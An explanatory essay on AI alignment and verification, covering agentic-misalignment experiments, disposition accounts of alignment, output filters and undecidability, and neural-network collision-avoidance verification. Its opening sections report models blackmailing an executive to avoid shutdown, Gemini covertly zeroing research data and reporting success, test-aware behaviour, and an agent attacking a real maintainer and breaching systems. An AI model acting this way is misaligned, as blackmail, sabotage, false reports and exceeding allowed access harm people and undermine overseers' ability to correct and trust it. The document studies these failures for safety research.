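These experiments show that the models could behave this way and that the pressure in the scenario affected their behavior. They can't show how often this would happen in real offices, because the researchers built the scenario to leave few other options, and email assistants very rarely find a compromising secret about the person who is about to shut them down.

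In another version, the researchers asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether it was in a test or a real deployment before it acted. It blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs where it stated that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those where it stated that it was a test. Believing the situation was real may not have caused the higher rate, because the researchers grouped the runs by what the model stated, and whatever led it to call a run a test may also have led it to behave well. To test for causation, an experiment would have to vary the evidence that the situation was real and measure the effect on behaviour. AISI did roughly this for Mythos 5 with its 16 clarifications, which made no difference to the model's attacks, although the model and the task were different from those in the Opus 4 test.

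Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) note in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* that Anthropic has since reported substantial progress on the blackmail scenarios. Their new scenarios revealed other failures. In one, a fictional research team at Google DeepMind plans to train away a model's internal representations of introspection, over the objections of the AI agent that runs the team's experiments. Gemini 3.1 Pro, acting as that agent, secretly sabotaged the work in 11 of 20 runs. In the most fully described run, it replaced the data with zeros and reported success. Only one of the other eleven models covertly sabotaged the work, and it did so once.

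In 12 of its 20 runs, Gemini wrote that it might be in a test. It covertly sabotaged the work in 7 of those 12 runs and in 4 of the other 8. Recognising a test therefore doesn't always coincide with better behaviour, though the numbers are small. Lynch and colleagues also warn against ranking models by these rates, because they were searching for failures and adjusted the scenarios to particular models as they went.

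### Alignment as a disposition

In another incident in 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to RTTNews' *AI Safety Debate Intensifies After OpenAI Model Breached Hugging Face Systems* (2026), some researchers saw this as a cybersecurity failure that better containment would prevent, while others saw it as an alignment failure that containment would not fix.

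Those who see an alignment failure in the incident can argue that misalignment is what philosophers call a *disposition*, a tendency to behave in a certain way under certain conditions. A thing can have a disposition even if those conditions never arise. A glass wrapped in foam is still fragile, because it would break if someone unwrapped it and dropped it. On this view, Mythos 5 was already misaligned before AISI connected it to the internet, and it would have been misaligned even in a sealed room.

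The AI researcher Paul Christiano gave the best-known definition of intent alignment in *Clarifying "AI alignment"* (2018). He imagines an assistant that buys apples because it thinks its user likes them, when the user really prefers oranges. Christiano counts the assistant as aligned because he uses the word to describe its motives, not its knowledge or ability. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) also treats alignment as a property of the model, defining it as whether the model reliably acts as intended and respects its limits. AISI says in the same post that test environments must prevent harm however the model behaves, so it evidently sees no conflict between defining alignment this way and requiring safe environments.

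Philosophers have found dispositions such as fragility hard to define. A fragile glass packed in foam would not break when struck, so being fragile can't simply mean that the glass would break if struck. "Finkish Dispositions" (David Lewis, 1997) discusses a glass guarded by a sorcerer, who will cast a spell to toughen it the moment anything hits it. The glass never breaks, though it is as fragile as any other. Lewis's solution is to ask whether the glass would break if it were struck and kept its internal structure for long enough. On this account, an exact copy of the glass is just as fragile, wherever it is.

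This fits AI systems fairly well, because developers can run the same weights in thousands of places. Filters and closed networks serve the same purpose as the foam.

Some dispositions do depend on the surroundings. Jennifer McKitrick, in "A Case for Extrinsic Dispositions" (2003), gives the example of a key with the power to open a particular door. If a locksmith changes the lock, the key loses this power, although its metal is unchanged. Outcome alignment resembles the key's power, while intent alignment is the better candidate for something like fragility. Someone who defends Christiano's definition can accept the whole argument that outcomes depend on the environment and still hold that a model's intent belongs to the artifact.

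### Testing the disposition view

Both of AISI's experiments give this view some support. Eight models behaved very differently in the same 100 scenarios, so the models themselves must differ in some way. Mythos 5 kept attacking through 16 changes to what it was told, which is what we would expect if it had a stable tendency to attack.

It is less clear whether that tendency was a bad intention. If Mythos 5 had honestly believed the maintainer was fictional, its attack would have been a mistake, like buying apples for somebody who likes oranges. This defence is hard to maintain because, in the replays, Mythos 5 kept attacking in settings where it answered, when asked, that a real person would suffer. However, the question and the attack took place in separate runs, so the model may have been able to recognise the harm without ever considering it during the task. Across the models that attacked,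 only 11 to 57% of attacking runs contained any explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems. The wording of the question also matters. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they saw a clear gap between answers and actions in three models, Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

Even on this charitable reading, intent seems to have failed to some degree. AISI wanted the flag by permitted means, and an agent trying to give AISI what it wanted would have cared whether its target was permitted. The apples defence is stronger in Anthropic's four incidents, where the agent was told in its instructions that there was no internet.

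The "DO NOT ATTACK" result is more awkward for the disposition view. A defender can reply that the weights give Mythos 5 a disposition to attack unless somebody forbids it, and usually to stop if somebody does. But any pattern of behaviour can be described this way. To call the model aligned or misaligned, we have to sum up many conditional tendencies in one word, which requires deciding which conditions count.

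Any glass will break under a heavy enough hammer, and David Manley and Ryan Wasserman argued in "On Linking Dispositions and Conditionals" (2008) that a thing is fragile if it would break in a suitable proportion of the relevant cases. For a glass, the relevant cases are the knocks of ordinary life, which everybody has a rough idea of. For a model, they are much less obvious. Mythos 5 attacked in 60% of AISI's scenarios. If one task in a thousand were like those scenarios, and it never attacked in any other, it would attack in 0.06% of its tasks. The weights are the same in both cases. The figures differ because of an assumption about how often each kind of situation occurs in the model's environment.

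Two models with the same score can also have different dispositions. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 never tried to deliver malicious code in AISI's scenarios. Opus 5.5 never developed and tested an attack on an outsider, and mostly gave scope or harm as its reason for stopping. GPT-5.5 sometimes developed and tested such an attack, and mostly gave practical obstacles as its reason for stopping. Someone who saw only that both models scored zero might give them the same affordances. If the written reasons are accurate, GPT-5.5 would be more dangerous than Opus 5.5 in a setting with fewer obstacles.

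Models that recognise tests are more like Lewis's enchanted glass. Suppose a model attacks whenever it has the opportunity, unless it suspects that somebody is testing its alignment. It will behave well in every test it recognises. The bad disposition is in the weights, as the disposition view holds, but those tests won't reveal it. Testers could try to read the disposition from the model's internal workings, or make the test realistic enough that the model doesn't suspect it.

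Making tests more realistic has limits. Models can also mistake real work for a test, and Järviniemi and colleagues cite an OpenAI figure of 0.76% for how often this kind of simulation awareness appeared in the company's internal use of a model. A model's belief that it is in a simulation is therefore weak evidence that it is in one. More realistic tests also expose outsiders more to what the model does. AISI's replays were safe because no real person could receive the malicious code. The July test used the live internet, which is how the agent came to attack a real maintainer.

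## An architecture that always halts and filters its outputs

If a model can recognise a test, its good behaviour in the test is weak evidence about what it will do elsewhere. An alternative is to build the system so that certain outputs can never leave it, whatever the model tends to do. *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) argues for this approach. It first shows that no program can check every AI model for alignment, then describes a design whose outputs always pass a given check.

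They assume that somebody has already written the check, a program called the *judge*, *J*. It takes an input *i* and an output *o* and returns 1 if *o* is an acceptable response to *i*, and 0 otherwise. They call a model *M* aligned if *J*(*i*, *M*(*i*)) = 1 for every input *i*. The inputs might be sensor readings and the outputs motor commands, or both might be text. *J* must reject at least one input-output pair and, for every input, accept at least one output.

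Suppose an AI model sets the dose on a hospital drug pump. Its input is the patient's recorded weight, and *J* accepts any dose up to 2 milligrams per kilogram. For a recorded weight of 70 kilograms, *J* accepts 140 milligrams and rejects 500.

### Why no program can check every model

A verifier would read the code of any model and the code of *J*, and report whether the model is aligned. For any such verifier, Melo and colleagues construct a model that it misjudges. The model contains a copy of the verifier and runs it on the model's own code. If the verdict is "aligned", the model returns an output that *J* rejects, such as 500 milligrams, so it is misaligned. If the verdict is "misaligned", the model returns acceptable doses for every input, so it is aligned.

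This is an instance of Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1951. The theorem concerns properties of what a program computes rather than how its code is written. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, the property is *undecidable*, meaning no algorithm can correctly decide, for every program, whether it has the property.

The proof relies on Alan Turing's result that no algorithm can tell, for every program, whether it will halt or run forever. Given any program *T*, we can build a new one that first runs *T*, ignores the result, and then behaves as a perfect pump controller. The new program gives correct doses if *T* halts and no doses if *T* runs forever. An algorithm that could always tell whether a program is a correct pump controller could therefore tell whether *T* halts, for every *T*, which Turing showed is impossible.

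Melo and colleagues stress that the theorem is about *arbitrary* models. No single method works for all of them, but engineers can still prove things about a particular model, especially one designed for the purpose. Melo and colleagues recommend starting from a few components that provably have the desired property and combining them only in ways that preserve it. Engineers could build infinitely many systems this way, each with a proof that it has the property.

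### Halting components and a filter

An ordinary neural network is a good component because it does a fixed amount of arithmetic for each input and so always halts. If its inputs are *L* bits long, there are 2ᴸ of them, and an engineer could in principle run the network on each one and pass the result to *J*. This takes about a million runs for 20-bit inputs, but for 300-bit inputs (less than 40 characters of text) it takes more runs than there are atoms in the observable universe.

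Melo and colleagues therefore suggest checking each output as the system produces it. The filtered system *F* works as follows:

*F*(*i*) = *M*(*i*) if *J*(*i*, *M*(*i*)) = 1, and *F*(*i*) = *o*⁺ otherwise

*o*⁺ is a fallback output that *J* accepts for the input *i*. In each case, *J* accepts the output, so *F* is aligned in the paper's sense. The only facts the proof uses about the programs are that *M* and *J* halt. A fallback always exists because *J* accepts at least one output for every input. If none is known, the filter can try possible outputs in order until *J* accepts one, although this could take a very long time.

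This guarantee is strong in some ways. It covers inputs that nobody has tested, and it covers a model that behaves well only when it recognises a test, because the filter stays in place after the test. The paper's example is a network that estimates the probability that a picture shows a cat. If the last step of the program limits the output to between 0 and 1, the output can't be 1.3, however badly the training went.

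But the filter doesn't change *M*. A model that tended to harm patients could still choose any dose between 0 and 140 milligrams for the 70-kilogram patient, and could withhold the drug from people who need it. Melo and colleagues describe their subject as inner alignment, but the guarantee covers only outputs. It doesn't establish that the model is pursuing the right goal, so it doesn't provide intent alignment.

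### What the judge has to know

Suppose a nurse types 70 kilograms for a child who weighs 17. The model proposes 140 milligrams, *J* accepts it, and the child receives more than 8 milligrams per kilogram, over four times the limit. The filter has worked exactly as proved, but *J* received the wrong weight, and nothing in the input showed the error.

To protect patients, *J* would have to accept a dose only if it is harmless in every world that fits the input. But if every dose, including none, does harm in some such world, *J* must reject them all, as in the earlier proof that no policy is safe in every world. That conflicts with the paper's requirement that *J* accept at least one output for every input. *J* can meet both requirements only if somebody narrows the set of worlds, for instance by assuming that a patient's true weight is at least 95% of the recorded weight. *J* would then cap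 the dose at 133 milligrams instead of 140. This assumption about the accuracy of scales and typing is a small world model, and the filter's protection depends on it.

The fallback, a dose of zero, is acceptable only for a patient who can do without the drug, so *J* needs information about the patient's condition here too.

Melo and colleagues acknowledge that defining *J* is the main practical difficulty, and they set it aside as the problem of outer alignment. That term usually refers to stating what people want. In the case of the child, everybody agrees that an overdose is bad, but *J* lacks a necessary fact. Writing a judge therefore requires both deciding which effects are acceptable and working out which outputs lead to them. The second task would remain even if philosophers settled every question about human values, and a filter that can't open the link in an email also fails at it.

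The paper contrasts its filter with methods that AI companies already use. The closest is Constitutional Classifiers, which uses trained models to detect and block harmful outputs. Melo and colleagues say that learned methods lack provable guarantees. But a filter built around a trained classifier also guarantees that every output passes the classifier. There is no proof that the classifier recognises harm, but a hand-written *J* also lacks that proof until somebody supplies one. Filtering either prompts or responses for harmful content also faces significant computational barriers under standard cryptographic assumptions, as *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) shows.

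### Whether halting makes alignment decidable

The paper also claims that ensuring a system halts makes its other properties decidable, "especially their alignment". The 2024 preprint, *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, made the same claim under a more cautious title. Both versions add that a decidable system may still be misaligned. Decidability means only that a verifier could always determine whether the system is aligned.

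The claim is correct if all inputs have a fixed length L, because a verifier can then check all 2ᴸ cases. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026) reads the result this way and reports that its own findings for finite models agree. But Melo and colleagues state the claim more generally, and it is false when inputs can be any length.

To see why, take any Turing machine *T* (an idealised computer running one fixed program) and write a program *P* that does the following with a whole number *n*:

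1. Run *T* for *n* steps.
2. If *T* has halted by then, return an output that *J* rejects.
3. Otherwise, return an output that *J* accepts.

*P* always halts because it never runs *T* for more than *n* steps. If *T* halts after, say, 5,000 steps, *P* misbehaves on every input of 5,000 or more. If *T* never halts, *P* never misbehaves. A verifier that could decide whether any such program is aligned could also decide whether any Turing machine halts, which is impossible, so no such verifier can exist.

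For instance, *T* might search for an even number above 2 that isn't the sum of two primes, and halt if it finds one. *P* is then aligned if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is true. *P* is a few lines long and certain to halt, but a verifier would have to settle the conjecture to determine whether *P* is aligned.

Matos (2016), in *Primitive recursive functions versus partial recursive functions*, considers programs in which the number of passes through each loop is fixed before the loop begins, so that every program halts. No algorithm can decide, for every such program, whether it returns 0 for some input. If we restrict the inputs, the question becomes decidable exactly when the set of possible inputs is finite. Alignment was therefore decidable in the paper's example because the system both always halted and had limited inputs.

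Halting has some value even without that limit. A tester who tries a halting program's inputs one by one will eventually find a violation if there is one, though no number of successful tests shows that there isn't. With a program that might not halt, the tester may also be unable to tell whether a missing answer is late or will never come. Some properties of halting programs also remain decidable over unlimited inputs. For example, an algorithm can decide what such a program does on the input 5 by running it. *A Rice-like theorem for primitive recursive functions* (Hoyrup, 2015) works out exactly which properties are decidable for programs of this kind.

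The counterexample doesn't affect the filter. If engineers put *P* inside a filter, *J* checks each output separately and the filter replaces any that *J* rejects. The filtered program is provably aligned with *J*, and the proof doesn't require knowing whether *T* halts. So Melo and colleagues are right to recommend building systems for which a proof exists, but their claim that alignment can be decided for every system that halts is too broad.

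### Agents in loops

Melo and colleagues themselves point out that loops can break the guarantee. A language model produces text piece by piece and might never produce the marker that ends its answer, so developers cut it off after a fixed length. An agent adds an outer loop, in which software runs the model, carries out the action it chose, and feeds the result back as new input. Websites, users and other programs can keep supplying input while the loop runs, so even if each input is short, their total length has no limit unless somebody imposes one. Melo and colleagues also note that a judge defined for a single response may never receive a final output from an agent that doesn't halt.

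What a model can compute also depends on its environment. Schuurmans (2023), in *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, shows that a deterministic language model that reads only a limited amount of text at once is a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states. Schuurmans connected one such model, Flan-U-PaLM 540B, to an external memory and, without changing its weights, had it simulate a universal Turing machine, which can run any program. Adding this affordance makes some previously decidable questions about the system undecidable.

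*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (Franco and Gershenson, 2026) proves a similar result for agents that run code. In its simplest example, the agent has a computer run a harmless program and, if that program halts, a dangerous one. The agent's own decision takes very little computation at each step and always halts. But the agent does something dangerous if and only if the harmless program halts, and no algorithm can decide, for every program and input, whether the program halts.

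Melo and colleagues propose capping the number of steps the system can take. The cap can be a counter in the surrounding software or a hidden parameter in the model that forces it into a final state after a certain number of passes. Its effect depends on what counts as a step. A program that performs at most 1,000 basic machine operations can read at most 1,000 symbols, so the cap also limits the input and makes every question about the program's behaviour decidable. Capping an agent's loop at 1,000 turns does not limit the input, because the agent could read an arbitrarily long web page in a single turn. For the same guarantee, engineers would also have to limit the length of each input.

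Even with both limits, the number of cases grows very quickly. An agent that receives *L* bits on each of *k* turns can receive 2ᵏᴸ different sequences of inputs. Melo and colleagues suggest aiming for a limit such as 2⁸⁰, which an agent receiving one eight-bit character per turn would reach after ten turns. Franco and Gershenson found that the bounded problem is PSPACE-complete. This puts it among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, and all known methods for such problems take exponential time in the worst case. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025), however, defines the problem differently and proves that a randomised algorithm can efficiently check safety over a limited number of steps, although no amount of oversight can certify safety over an unlimited future.

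The paper also suggests giving the system an incentive to stop. Its utility would be *R*(*s*) − *C*(*t*), where *R*(*s*) is the reward for reaching state *s* and *C*(*t*) is a penalty that rises with time until it exceeds any possible reward. This is weaker than a counter, which stops the system whatever its goals are. The penalty works only if the trained system actually pursues the utility function its designers wrote, so it depends on inner alignment, which the architecture was supposed to make unnecessary.

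Stopping the program also doesn't stop its effects. If a cap had halted Mythos 5 just after it submitted malicious code to the open-source project, the code would still have been waiting for the maintainer's approval.

In a loop, actions that are acceptable one at a time can be harmful together. If the filter *J* allows any payment below £1,000, an agent can make ten payments of £900. Engineers can solve this by giving *J* the full history. But earlier actions may leave no acceptable option. A car travelling at 30 metres per second and braking at 8 metres per second squared needs about 56 metres to stop. If *J* starts rejecting commands only when a wall is 50 metres ahead, every command it could accept leads to a crash. To avoid this, *J* has to reject commands that would make a later crash unavoidable, which requires a model of how the car moves.

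### The state of the world as an input

In the pump example, the judge never receives the child's real weight. *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) seems to avoid this limitation. Its "harming problem" is to find a function *Harm*(*R*, *D*) that decides whether running a program *R* on data *D* will harm humans. For a superintelligent machine, *D* is the state of the world.

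They prove that no algorithm computes this function for all programs and data. The proof uses a program that runs an arbitrary Turing machine and then, if that machine halts, carries out an instruction called *HarmHumans*. The program therefore harms humans if and only if the Turing machine halts.

This proof depends on programs that may run forever. If *R* always halts, someone with a complete description of *D* could run *R* in a sealed simulation and see whether it reaches *HarmHumans*. Halting therefore makes the harming problem decidable for one program and one world, as Melo and colleagues would expect. The difficulty returns if we ask whether the program is harmless in every possible world, because the set of worlds may be infinite.

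Alfonseca and colleagues reject restrictions on programs and inputs. They argue that people will want superintelligent machines for problems such as epidemics, poverty and climate change, and that those problems are too broad for formal verification. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, points out that the theorem rules out only a procedure that works for arbitrary programs. It compares this with mathematics, where no procedure can prove or refute every statement but people can still prove Pythagoras' theorem. It adds that engineers could design an AI system that doesn't run arbitrary subroutines.

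CSER is right about what the theorem rules out. Its suggestion about subroutines has become harder to follow, since developers now routinely let agents write and run their own code, as AISI did with Mythos 5. Engineers can still require an agent's computer to run only programs that a checker has proved safe. Some safe programs will fail the check, because by Rice's theorem no checker can approve every safe program and reject every unsafe one. How much this limits the agent depends on how many useful programs the checker blocks.

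Although the state of the world is part of the input, this proof also leaves out the facts that make an action harmful. *HarmHumans* is harmful by definition, so nobody has to work out its effects on people. Undecidability is therefore a different obstacle from missing information about the environment. Even someone who could solve the halting problem would still have to check the environment for stairs before trusting the staircase robot.

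### Finite environments and self-modification

*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) replies directly to Melo and colleagues. The paper accepts that a verifier can check a halting system in one fixed, finite environment, but argues that a general AI system needs a guarantee covering every finite environment it might meet. Boris Trakhtenbrot published a proof in 1950 that no algorithm can decide, for every statement of a standard logical language, whether it is true in all finite structures. The proof represents the run of a Turing machine as a grid of times and memory cells. A finite grid can contain a complete run only if the machine halts. The proof resembles the counterexample above, with the size of the environment in place of the number *n*.

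The result is correct, but it limits algorithms that have to handle every case. Engineers may need only one proof. For example, the claim that a robot never falls in a building without drops covers infinitely many finite buildings, and its proof is a single line. Engineers can also choose which environments to cover, as they do when they specify the conditions in which a self-driving car may operate.

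In the second half of the paper, Gumbau Mezquita models self-modification as a rule that turns one program into the next. The paper proves that for some rules, no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether the next version will be safe if the current one is. It concludes from this that only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can have a lasting certificate of safety.

That conclusion is too strong. Suppose a system may change its model in any way, as long as the new model halts and its outputs still pass through the same filter. The system's behaviour could keep changing forever, but *J* would accept every output of every version. The theorem doesn't apply to this rule, because the rule never turns an acceptable system into an unacceptable one. Gumbau Mezquita allows for such restrictions and says they sacrifice some capacity for self-improvement. Here the system loses the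 ability to produce outputs that *J* rejects, including any that *J* rejects by mistake.

A second option in the paper is to pause the system after each change and verify it again before it resumes. This takes time, but if the system keeps running during verification, the version in use is unchecked until verification finishes. Testing is faster than proof but can miss changes. Gumbau Mezquita constructs a sequence of systems in which each version passes every test so far and fails on the next untried input.

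Keeping the same filter avoids these problems only if the system can't alter it. If the model can write to the memory that stores the filter's code, it can remove the filter, after which the proof about *F* no longer describes the running program. Whether the model can do this depends on the computer's access permissions and hardware, so engineers have to check those as well as the filter's code.

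## Aircraft collision avoidance: checking the network and checking the flight

A filter that keeps a car from crashing needs a model of how the car moves. Engineers have good models of how aircraft move. A few numbers describe where two planes are and how fast they are flying, and simple equations describe how those numbers change. This has let researchers check one set of neural networks in two ways. *Open-loop verification* proves facts about the outputs a network gives for particular inputs. *Closed-loop verification* also covers the aircraft that follow the network's advice.

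The networks belong to a prototype of ACAS Xu, a system that tells an unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid another aircraft. Its designers worked out the best advice in advance and stored it in a table. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) reports that this table took up more than 2 gigabytes, which raised concerns about whether certified aircraft computers had enough memory for it. Developers therefore trained neural networks to reproduce its advice in less than 3 megabytes.

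The aircraft that receives the advice is the *ownship*, and the other is the *intruder*. The system has seven inputs:

- the distance between the two aircraft
- the direction of the intruder, relative to the ownship's heading
- the intruder's heading, relative to the ownship's heading
- the ownship's speed
- the intruder's speed
- the time until the aircraft lose their vertical separation
- the previous advice

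There are five possible outputs. "Clear of conflict" means that the ownship needn't turn. The other four are weak left and right turns, at 1.5 degrees per second, and strong left and right turns, at 3 degrees per second.

The designers trained 45 separate networks, one for each combination of the five possible previous advisories and nine values of the time until loss of separation. Each network takes the other five inputs and scores every possible advisory, and the system issues the one with the lowest score. Each network has six hidden layers of 50 units and about 13,000 weights.

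### What Reluplex proved

Each hidden unit is a ReLU, which computes a weighted sum and returns it if it is positive, or 0 otherwise. If we knew which case applied to each unit, the network would reduce to linear equations, and the standard simplex algorithm could determine whether any permitted input leads to a forbidden output. But 300 units have 2³⁰⁰ combinations of cases. Katz and colleagues extended simplex so that it can temporarily break the ReLU rule and repair the violations as it goes. Their algorithm, Reluplex, considers the two cases separately only for units that it has to repair repeatedly, which were often only about 10% of the units.

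Katz and colleagues tested ten properties. One of them concerns an intruder that is straight ahead and flying towards the ownship. It applies when:

- the distance is between 1,500 and 1,800 feet
- the intruder's direction is within 0.06 radians (about 3.4 degrees) of straight ahead
- the intruder's relative heading is at least 3.10 radians, where 3.14 would be exactly opposite
- the ownship's speed is at least 980 feet per second
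- the intruder's speed is at least 960 feet per second

Under these conditions, "clear of conflict" must not have the lowest score, so the network has to advise a turn. Reluplex proved this for all 42 networks tested, in about eight hours. It also proved five other properties for every network tested, and another for 41 of 45 networks, timing out on the other four. For one further property, it timed out without reaching a result.

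The remaining two properties were false. One was that "clear of conflict" never gets the worst score when the intruder is far away and much slower than the ownship. This property failed on 35 of 36 networks, but Katz and colleagues judged the behaviour acceptable because the networks have a strong bias towards repeating their previous advice. The other failure was a real error in a network, which disagreed with the original table, and they planned to fix it by retraining.

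The property about the oncoming intruder doesn't guarantee that the turn will help. The two aircraft approach each other at 1,940 feet per second or more. Engineers define a near mid-air collision (a collision, for short) as coming within 500 feet horizontally with no vertical separation. Starting 1,800 feet apart, the aircraft close to 500 feet in less than 0.7 seconds, during which a strong turn changes the ownship's heading by about 2 degrees. If they are at the same altitude, they will collide whatever the network advises, and the property will still be true. Katz and colleagues didn't claim that following the advice avoids collisions, and left verifying this to future work.

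### Putting the networks in a flight

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, connected the 45 networks to a model of flight. Their assumptions favoured the system. The intruder flies in a straight line at constant speed. The ownship also keeps a constant speed and follows every turn advisory immediately and exactly, and the sensors are perfect. A real system would have to handle much more, but it should at least be safe under these conditions.

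Bak and Tran worked backwards from collisions. They took a small set of collision states and calculated where the aircraft could have been one second earlier. Then they ran the networks on those earlier states, discarded any in which the networks would have given different advice, and repeated the process second by second. If no earlier states remain, no flight leads to those collisions. If the search gets back to a distance of more than 60,760 feet (ten nautical miles), where the system isn't yet active, it has found a complete flight that ends in a collision.

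To make the number of cases finite, they rounded positions, speeds and headings before passing them to the networks. All states that round to the same values then get the same advice, so one run of the network covers them all. Their first attempt divided the possible collisions into 1,267,200 sets and usually found a collision within a minute. When they replayed such flights with the original networks and no rounding, the aircraft still collided.

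The method could also prove safety in narrower conditions. For ownship speeds between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second, it checked 3.7 million cases in about 32 minutes and found no collisions. At speeds between 950 and 1,000 feet per second, it found collisions, including one in the original system at 964 feet per second.

The proof covers only the rounded system, and the model checks for collisions only once a second. Two aircraft flying head-on, each at 1,200 feet per second, get 2,400 feet closer between checks. The collision zone is only 1,000 feet across, so the model could miss a collision. Bak and Tran say their analysis could be extended to continuous time. Neither simplification affects the collisions they found, because those occurred at checked moments in the unrounded system.

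They also ran random simulations for comparison. With both aircraft at the same altitude, about one in 88,000 encounters ended in a collision. In 150 million encounters, the simulations never produced a collision with an ownship faster than 452 feet per second, while the backward search found one at 882. The simulations drew speeds and angles evenly from their whole ranges, so these rates don't measure how often aircraft would collide in real traffic. The networks might still prevent many more collisions than they cause, but even a system that does so can steer an aircraft into a collision the aircraft would otherwise have avoided.

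### One encounter, second by second

That happened in one of the flights Bak and Tran found. The two aircraft are at the same altitude, with the ownship flying at 114 feet per second (78 miles per hour) and the intruder at 1,100 feet per second (750 miles per hour). The intruder is approaching from behind, on the ownship's left. The ownship is already about 2,200 feet to one side of the intruder's path and moving further away from it. If both kept flying straight, they would pass about 4,250 feet apart.

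| Step (one per second) | Distance in feet | Advice | Ownship's total turn so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61,462 | clear of conflict | 0° |
| 8 | 54,540 | weak right | 0° |
| 30 | 32,849 | weak right | 33° |
| 55 | 7,604 | strong right | 70.5° |
| 61 | 1,299 | strong right | 85.5° |
| 62 | 254 | strong right | 88.5° |

At step 8, the network advises a weak right turn, towards the intruder's path. It gives the same advice for 47 seconds and then alternates between strong and weak right turns. By the end, the ownship has turned almost 90 degrees and flown back into the intruder's path.

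None of the ten properties that Katz and colleagues tested applies at any point in this flight, because each is about other speeds, headings or networks. All ten could be true and the aircraft would still collide. The advice also satisfies, at every step, two more properties that are easy to write and sound sensible: "advise some turn whenever an intruder at the same altitude is approaching from within 50,000 feet" and "never switch directly from a right turn to a left turn".

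The right turn is a mistake because of where it leads almost a minute later. A property that ruled it out would have to specify which turns, from this position and at these speeds, keep the aircraft apart, and writing that property requires a model of the flight.

### Proofs without a time limit

*Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024) uses the model of motion to derive the property the network must satisfy. The method starts with a *control envelope*, a rule for which actions a controller may take in each situation. Researchers prove that any controller that stays within the envelope is safe, using differential dynamic logic, a logic for systems that combine computer decisions with continuous motion. Software then checks that the network stays within the envelope.

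One example is a car following another car that drives at constant speed. If the rear car is approaching at relative speed *v* and can brake at a rate *B*, it needs a gap of *v*²/2*B* to avoid a crash. The envelope always permits full braking, and permits any other action only if the gap will still be long enough at the controller's next decision. So if the gap is long enough at the start, it stays long enough however long the trip lasts. The software searches for a situation in which the gap is long enough but the network outputs an action the envelope forbids. If there is none, the network is safe too.

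In Jackson and Zave's rule (*E*, *S* ⊢ *R*), *E* is the equations of motion, *S* is the envelope, and *R* is the absence of crashes.

One cruise-control network gave unsafe commands for about 3% of its inputs. After Teuber and colleagues retrained it on those cases, their tool proved it safe for unlimited time except when the cars were very close together. They also tried four existing closed-loop tools on 0.009% of the original network's possible states. One proved safety for a tenth of a second, and the other three were inconclusive.

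Their main test was a relative of ACAS Xu that advises pilots to climb or descend. Its networks have 270 hidden units each, and again the previous advice determines which network runs. The researchers took the envelope from earlier work on collision avoidance and checked eight networks against it:

- After "do not climb" or "do not descend", the network's next advice never leads to a collision, provided the aircraft start in a situation from which the envelope can keep them safe.
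- After each of the other six advisories, the network sometimes gives unsafe advice. In one example, it has told the pilot to climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more, and then tells the pilot to descend at that rate instead. The aircraft collide six seconds later.

These results don't show that the whole system is safe, because it may switch from one of the two safe networks to an unsafe one when the advice changes.

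The proofs also assume that the pilot accelerates towards the advised rate of climb or descent at no less than a quarter of the acceleration due to gravity, or a third for strengthened advice. A pilot in level flight who is told to climb at 1,500 feet per minute therefore has about three seconds to reach that rate. The proofs don't cover pilots who respond more slowly. The analysis also leaves out "clear of conflict" advice and assumes that the intruder is in level flight. When the researchers let the intruder climb or descend, a partial search found collisions even after "do not climb" and "do not descend" advice.

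Another of their experiments shows how much a safety result can depend on what the model allows the environment to do. They trained a network to steer a Zeppelin around obstacles in gusty wind, and it flew for 30,000 time steps without crashing. Verification then found that its actions were potentially unsafe in large parts of the input space. The simulator had generated gusts at random, and the dangerous sequences of gusts were extremely rare. The verifier treated the wind as Knightian uncertainty and checked every permitted sequence, however unlikely.

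### When the computer departs from the model

A proof about a network also relies on a model of the computer that runs it. Many verifiers assume exact arithmetic with real numbers, but computers use *floating-point* arithmetic, which rounds the result of each calculation. The verifier may round too. Katz and colleagues used floating-point arithmetic in Reluplex because exact arithmetic is much slower. They added safeguards to keep errors from accumulating but acknowledged that these don't guarantee correct results.

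Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that rounding can make a verifier's guarantees false, using image classifiers rather than ACAS Xu. For each image, a verifier had certified that no change below a certain size would alter the network's classification. Jia and Rinard adjusted the image's brightness until the verifier could only just certify this. They then found the permitted change that came closest to altering the classification, and added tiny random adjustments until rounding errors caused the network to classify the image differently.

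This worked in 82 of 320 cases (64 images, each tested with five ways of running the network). On one graphics processor, it worked for 8 of the 64 images with ordinary matrix multiplication and for 32 with a faster method that had larger rounding errors. The weights were the same, so whether the verifier's claim was true depended on the multiplication method.

Jia and Rinard chose their brightness levels to make the attack easier, but *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) later found similar violations for unaltered test images. Both studies deliberately searched for rare inputs. In a collision avoidance system, errors this small would matter only when two pieces of advice had almost equal scores, and nobody would normally steer the aircraft towards such a situation. The errors still leave a gap in a proof that is supposed to cover every input.

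Engineers can close the gap by having the verifier calculate how large the rounding errors could be, but the result then holds only for particular ways of running the network. They can also restrict the network to coarsely rounded values, so that small errors disappear. Bak and Tran largely avoid the problem because they run the networks instead of reasoning about them, but their results could still differ on an aircraft computer that rounds differently.

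### Closed-loop verification in 2025 and 2026

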